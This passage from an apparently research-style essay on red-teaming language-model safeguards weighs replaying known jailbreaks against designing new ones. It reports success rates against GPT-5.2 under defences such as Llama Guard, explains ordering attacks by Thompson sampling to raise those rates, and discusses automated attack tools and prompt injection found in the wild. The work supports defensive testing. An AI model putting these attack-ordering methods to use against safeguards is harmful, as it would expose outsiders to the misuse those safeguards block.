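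They compared four ways of ordering the attacks. The simplest used each attack's success rate on 50 other requests. The others added a language model's judgement of which attacks suited the request, feedback from earlier requests in the same test, or both. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own and with each of three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intention behind a prompt, SmoothLLM compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt, and Llama Guard is a classifier.

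| Defence | Past success rates only | With a model's judgement | With feedback | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Backtranslation | 62.0% | 67.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 51.0% | 54.0% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard | 19.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

Ranking attacks by their past success rates was very useful when nothing had changed. Against undefended GPT-5.2, attacks tried in that order succeeded on 77% of requests, compared with 19% in a random order. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was much easier to attack, the figures were 99% and 83%. But adding Llama Guard made the old ranking unreliable. The most successful attack dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had been seventh became first.

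The feedback method, Thompson sampling, keeps a record for each attack, which starts with the attack's past success rate counted as five trials. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that no estimate starts at 0% or 100%. An attack that used to succeed 60% of the time therefore starts with four successes and three failures, an estimate of 57%. If it then fails three times against the new defence, the estimate falls to 40%. Before each request, the method randomly draws a plausible success rate for every attack from its record and tries the attacks with the highest draws first. An attack with few trials sometimes gets a high draw, which lets the team find out whether it works.

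With Llama Guard in place, changing only the order of the attacks raised their success rate from 19% to 34.6%. A team that limits its attempts therefore has to report how it ordered them. It should also stop relying on old rankings after it changes a safeguard. However, using a language model to choose the order takes extra tokens. Against Llama Guard, the combined method used about 10,700 tokens per request on the attacks and another 11,800 on choosing their order, although about 90% of the input for that choice came from a cache.

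The study doesn't settle how a team should divide its hours. The researchers invented no attacks, made no repairs and didn't count staff hours, so the results can't show when a team should stop replaying attacks and start designing them. The study's objective also differs from a defender's. A method that stops at the first success can use the same strong attack on every request, while a team making repairs wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible. Once an attack has worked on several requests, the team learns more by trying one that exploits a different weakness.

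### Conditions that move hours

Changing one assumption at a time in the invented example shows how far different conditions move the split.

| Change to the example | Self-attack, hours | Replay, hours | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 44 | 27.5 |
| Before launch, replay removes common loss a fifth as fast | 200 | 0 | 35.6 |
| Novel loss rises to 500 | 200 | 0 | 89.7 |
| Poor detection halves the rate at which replay removes common loss | 169 | 31 | 34.1 |
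| Half of the common loss happens before any repair | 176 | 24 | 52.9 |
| Half of the common loss that the team prevents becomes novel loss | 165 | 35 | 32.5 |
| Automation doubles both self-attack rates | 161 | 39 | 7.6 |
| The same automation also doubles the novel loss | 178 | 22 | 10.8 |

Before launch, a team has no real attacks on its own product and must borrow attacks on other products. Jain and colleagues found that old attacks worked about a fifth as often on other models as on the one they had beaten. If borrowing makes replay less productive by the same factor, which is only a guess, the best plan in the example has no replay. The team should still run well-known public attacks before launch, because people will try them on the first day and an automated run takes little staff time. After launch, the team can collect attacks that fit its product, which makes replay more productive.

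The harm from a single successful attack has a similar effect. In the example, the whole budget goes to self-attack once the loss from a novel attack passes about 450, or seven and a half times the loss from a common one. For a harm as bad as a mass-casualty weapon, a more basic reason to prefer self-attack is that with replay, as in the earlier timing example, even an instant repair comes after the first success.

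When a single successful attack does less harm, reacting to real attacks can work surprisingly well. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) modelled a company and an attacker who take turns. The company divides its security budget among the possible steps of an attack, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker. The attacker sees the division and chooses a route, which the company then sees. A company that gradually moves money towards the steps attackers use, without overreacting to the latest attack, wastes nothing on attacks that nobody makes and eventually does almost as well as the best fixed plan made with full knowledge of the system.

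This result holds only if no single attack can be catastrophic, the company can move its budget without penalty, and it can see the attacks. Barth and colleagues also measure success by how little attackers gain for what they spend, which is of little use for judging a defense against someone who wants to cause harm at any price. The model also fits poorly when a jailbreak can be copied without effort, because the next attacker doesn't have to repeat the work of finding it. Finally, they compare the reactive company with one that follows a fixed plan, which doesn't describe a team that keeps attacking its own safeguard and adjusting to the results.

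Uncertainty about the attackers is another reason to wait. Böhme and Moore modelled a company that faces 25 possible attacks and can only guess how much each would cost the attacker, who always chooses the least expensive. With moderate uncertainty, a company that had to choose all its defences at the start bought 12. If it could add more later, it started with nine and let the attackers reveal the next weak point. It then suffered attacks in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%, but the return on its security spending rose from 31% to 53%. With much more uncertainty, a company that had to choose at the start bought none, while one that could add more later started with seven.

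In this model, an attack costs the company $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, and harm to anyone else doesn't count. Böhme and Moore point out that the public may therefore want more protection than the company would choose. This matters a lot for language models, because misuse mostly harms outsiders. A related model in *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) treats security work before release as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty as well as raise the attacker's costs. Attacking its own safeguard early can likewise make a team less uncertain about where later hours would be most useful.

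If a team detects too few real attacks, each hour spent collecting them produces less, and the best split moves towards self-attack. But the team can also spend some of its time improving detection. In the example, if better detection doubled the replay rate from 0.015 back to 0.03, it would be worth spending up to about 25 of the 200 hours on it.

Repair delay reduces the value of replay. If half of the common loss happens before the fix, the team should count only the other half when dividing its hours, which moves about 20 hours from replay to self-attack. Repairs can wait a little longer for a weakness that nobody outside the team has found.

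Replay looks more effective than it is when blocked attackers switch methods. In the table row where half of the prevented common loss turns into novel loss, replay alone would still remove nearly all the common loss, but it would reduce the total loss by only a third instead of about half. The more readily attackers switch methods, the more the team should value repairs that cover a whole class of weaknesses.

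Automating self-attack doesn't necessarily justify spending more hours on it, because faster work also uses up its opportunities sooner. In the example, doubling both self-attack rates cuts the loss from 27.5 to 7.6 but hardly changes the best split. If automation helps only with novel attacks, the best number of self-attack hours falls to 137. The balance moves clearly towards self-attack when attackers get the same tools and novel attacks become more common.

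Automated attack tools now need little human skill. Hu and colleagues gave their attacking model no human-written strategies, yet, as scored by an automated judge, it succeeded on 99.5% of a standard set of harmful requests against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5, both now old models. They also report that it still worked after developers had retrained the target against weaknesses found in an earlier round, so a team that automates its attacks should plan to run them repeatedly.

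### Do most attackers use simple methods?

Some security researchers would object to giving self-attack so many hours. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, while researchers concentrate on sophisticated algorithms. If they are right, a team that spends most of its time on elaborate attacks is preparing for attacks it will seldom face.

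Researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. A security company also gave them about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that its phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most differed from anything in the detector's training data, and the researchers examined a small number of the rest by hand. The tricks on the pages they examined had been around for decades and still worked. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

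Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defenders should compare what an attack costs with what the attacker gains, and that a defence can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) similarly argue that many adversarial threats are too unlikely to justify a robust model, or have a better solution outside machine learning. For an agent, that might mean requiring the user's confirmation before every payment.

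More recent evidence about prompt injection suggests the same thing. Google searched a large public archive of web pages for known kinds of injection and, according to SecurityWeek, found that malicious attempts were increasing but remained fairly unsophisticated. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google attributed most of the injections to website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. None of this shows how common attacks are overall. The security company Palo Alto Networks has also described obfuscated injections on real websites, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that the company's report doesn't estimate how common they are.

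An attacker doesn't need gradients to adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats, which needs no mathematics and no access to the model's internals. People who reword a prompt until it works are doing much the same by hand. The important distinction for a safeguard is therefore between attackers who stop after one attempt and those who keep trying.

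The evidence also over-represents attacks that are easy to notice. Google looked for known patterns, so its search could easily have missed new ones. The phishing pages came from cases where the detector was unsure, which excludes any that it confidently mistook for harmless. An incident database contains only incidents that someone noticed, understood and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

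The threat can also change quickly. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But templates let unskilled people use attacks that skilled people wrote, and agents that can send emails or make payments give people more reason to write such templates.

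In the allocation model, the simple-attacker argument is a claim that the novel loss is small. With a novel loss of 10, or a seventh of the total, the best plan still includes 88 hours of self-attack, because the useful replay work runs out. The best plan drops self-attack entirely only when the novel loss falls below about 0.5, less than 1% of the common loss. The argument is much stronger when the budget is smaller. If the novel loss is 10 and the team has fewer than about 97 hours, the best plan spends all of them on replay.

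Self-attack can also be simple. Most of the phishing pages were unlike anything in the training data, so the detector's developers might have learned more from trying simple new attacks than from old examples or gradient calculations. A safeguard team can spend some of its self-attack hours on obvious attacks that nobody has yet tried on its product.

### What to report

A team that divides its hours should also report the results separately, because each kind of work measures something different. The four entries in the template below use invented numbers. All four should describe the same version of the safeguard with the same settings.

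| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replay score | Attack success rate for exact copies and for changed copies; number of techniques and when the team collected them; runs per attack, and the order if the team limited its attempts | 1% of 400 exact copies and 6% of 400 changed copies; 12 techniques collected from January to June; five runs each, with one success enough to count |
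| Adaptive score, with effort | Attack success rate and what counts as a success; who attacked and what they knew and saw; hours, queries and computing | 40% of 80 tasks; two staff testers and one program, with full knowledge of the design and the classifier's scores; 156 staff hours and 30,000 queries |
| Held-out status | For each set of attacks, whether the team used it to build, train or tune the safeguard, and how it separated the sets | Replay attacks: separated from the repair data by technique and date, never used for tuning. Adaptive attacks: new, but the program had also supplied training data |
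| False refusals | Share of harmless requests blocked, in ordinary traffic and among requests that resemble attacks | 0.1% of 20,000 ordinary requests and 7% of 300 look-alikes |

The adaptive entry should record both hours and queries. In the phishing contest, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. The order of submission suggests that the winners' attack may have taken more time, even though it used fewer queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning and found that only three gave a cost in money and none measured human effort. If the adaptive entry includes a discovery rate, it should also give a range, because a rate based on one or two finds is very uncertain.

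The held-out entry changes how readers should interpret the scores above it. In the example, the replay score fairly measures the safeguard against techniques the team left out of its repairs. The adaptive score may be too low, because the safeguard had already trained on attacks by the same program.

The team should never merge these entries into one number. Suppose one safeguard lets through 1% of replayed attacks and 39% of adaptive ones, and another lets through 20% of each. Both average 20%, but they need different work. The first safeguard's team should look for new attacks and a broader defence, while the second's should begin with the old attacks that still succeed, since anyone can copy them. If the number also included false refusals, a team could improve it by blocking more harmless requests. If it pooled all the attacks, a team could lower it by adding a thousand old attacks that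 the safeguard already stops.
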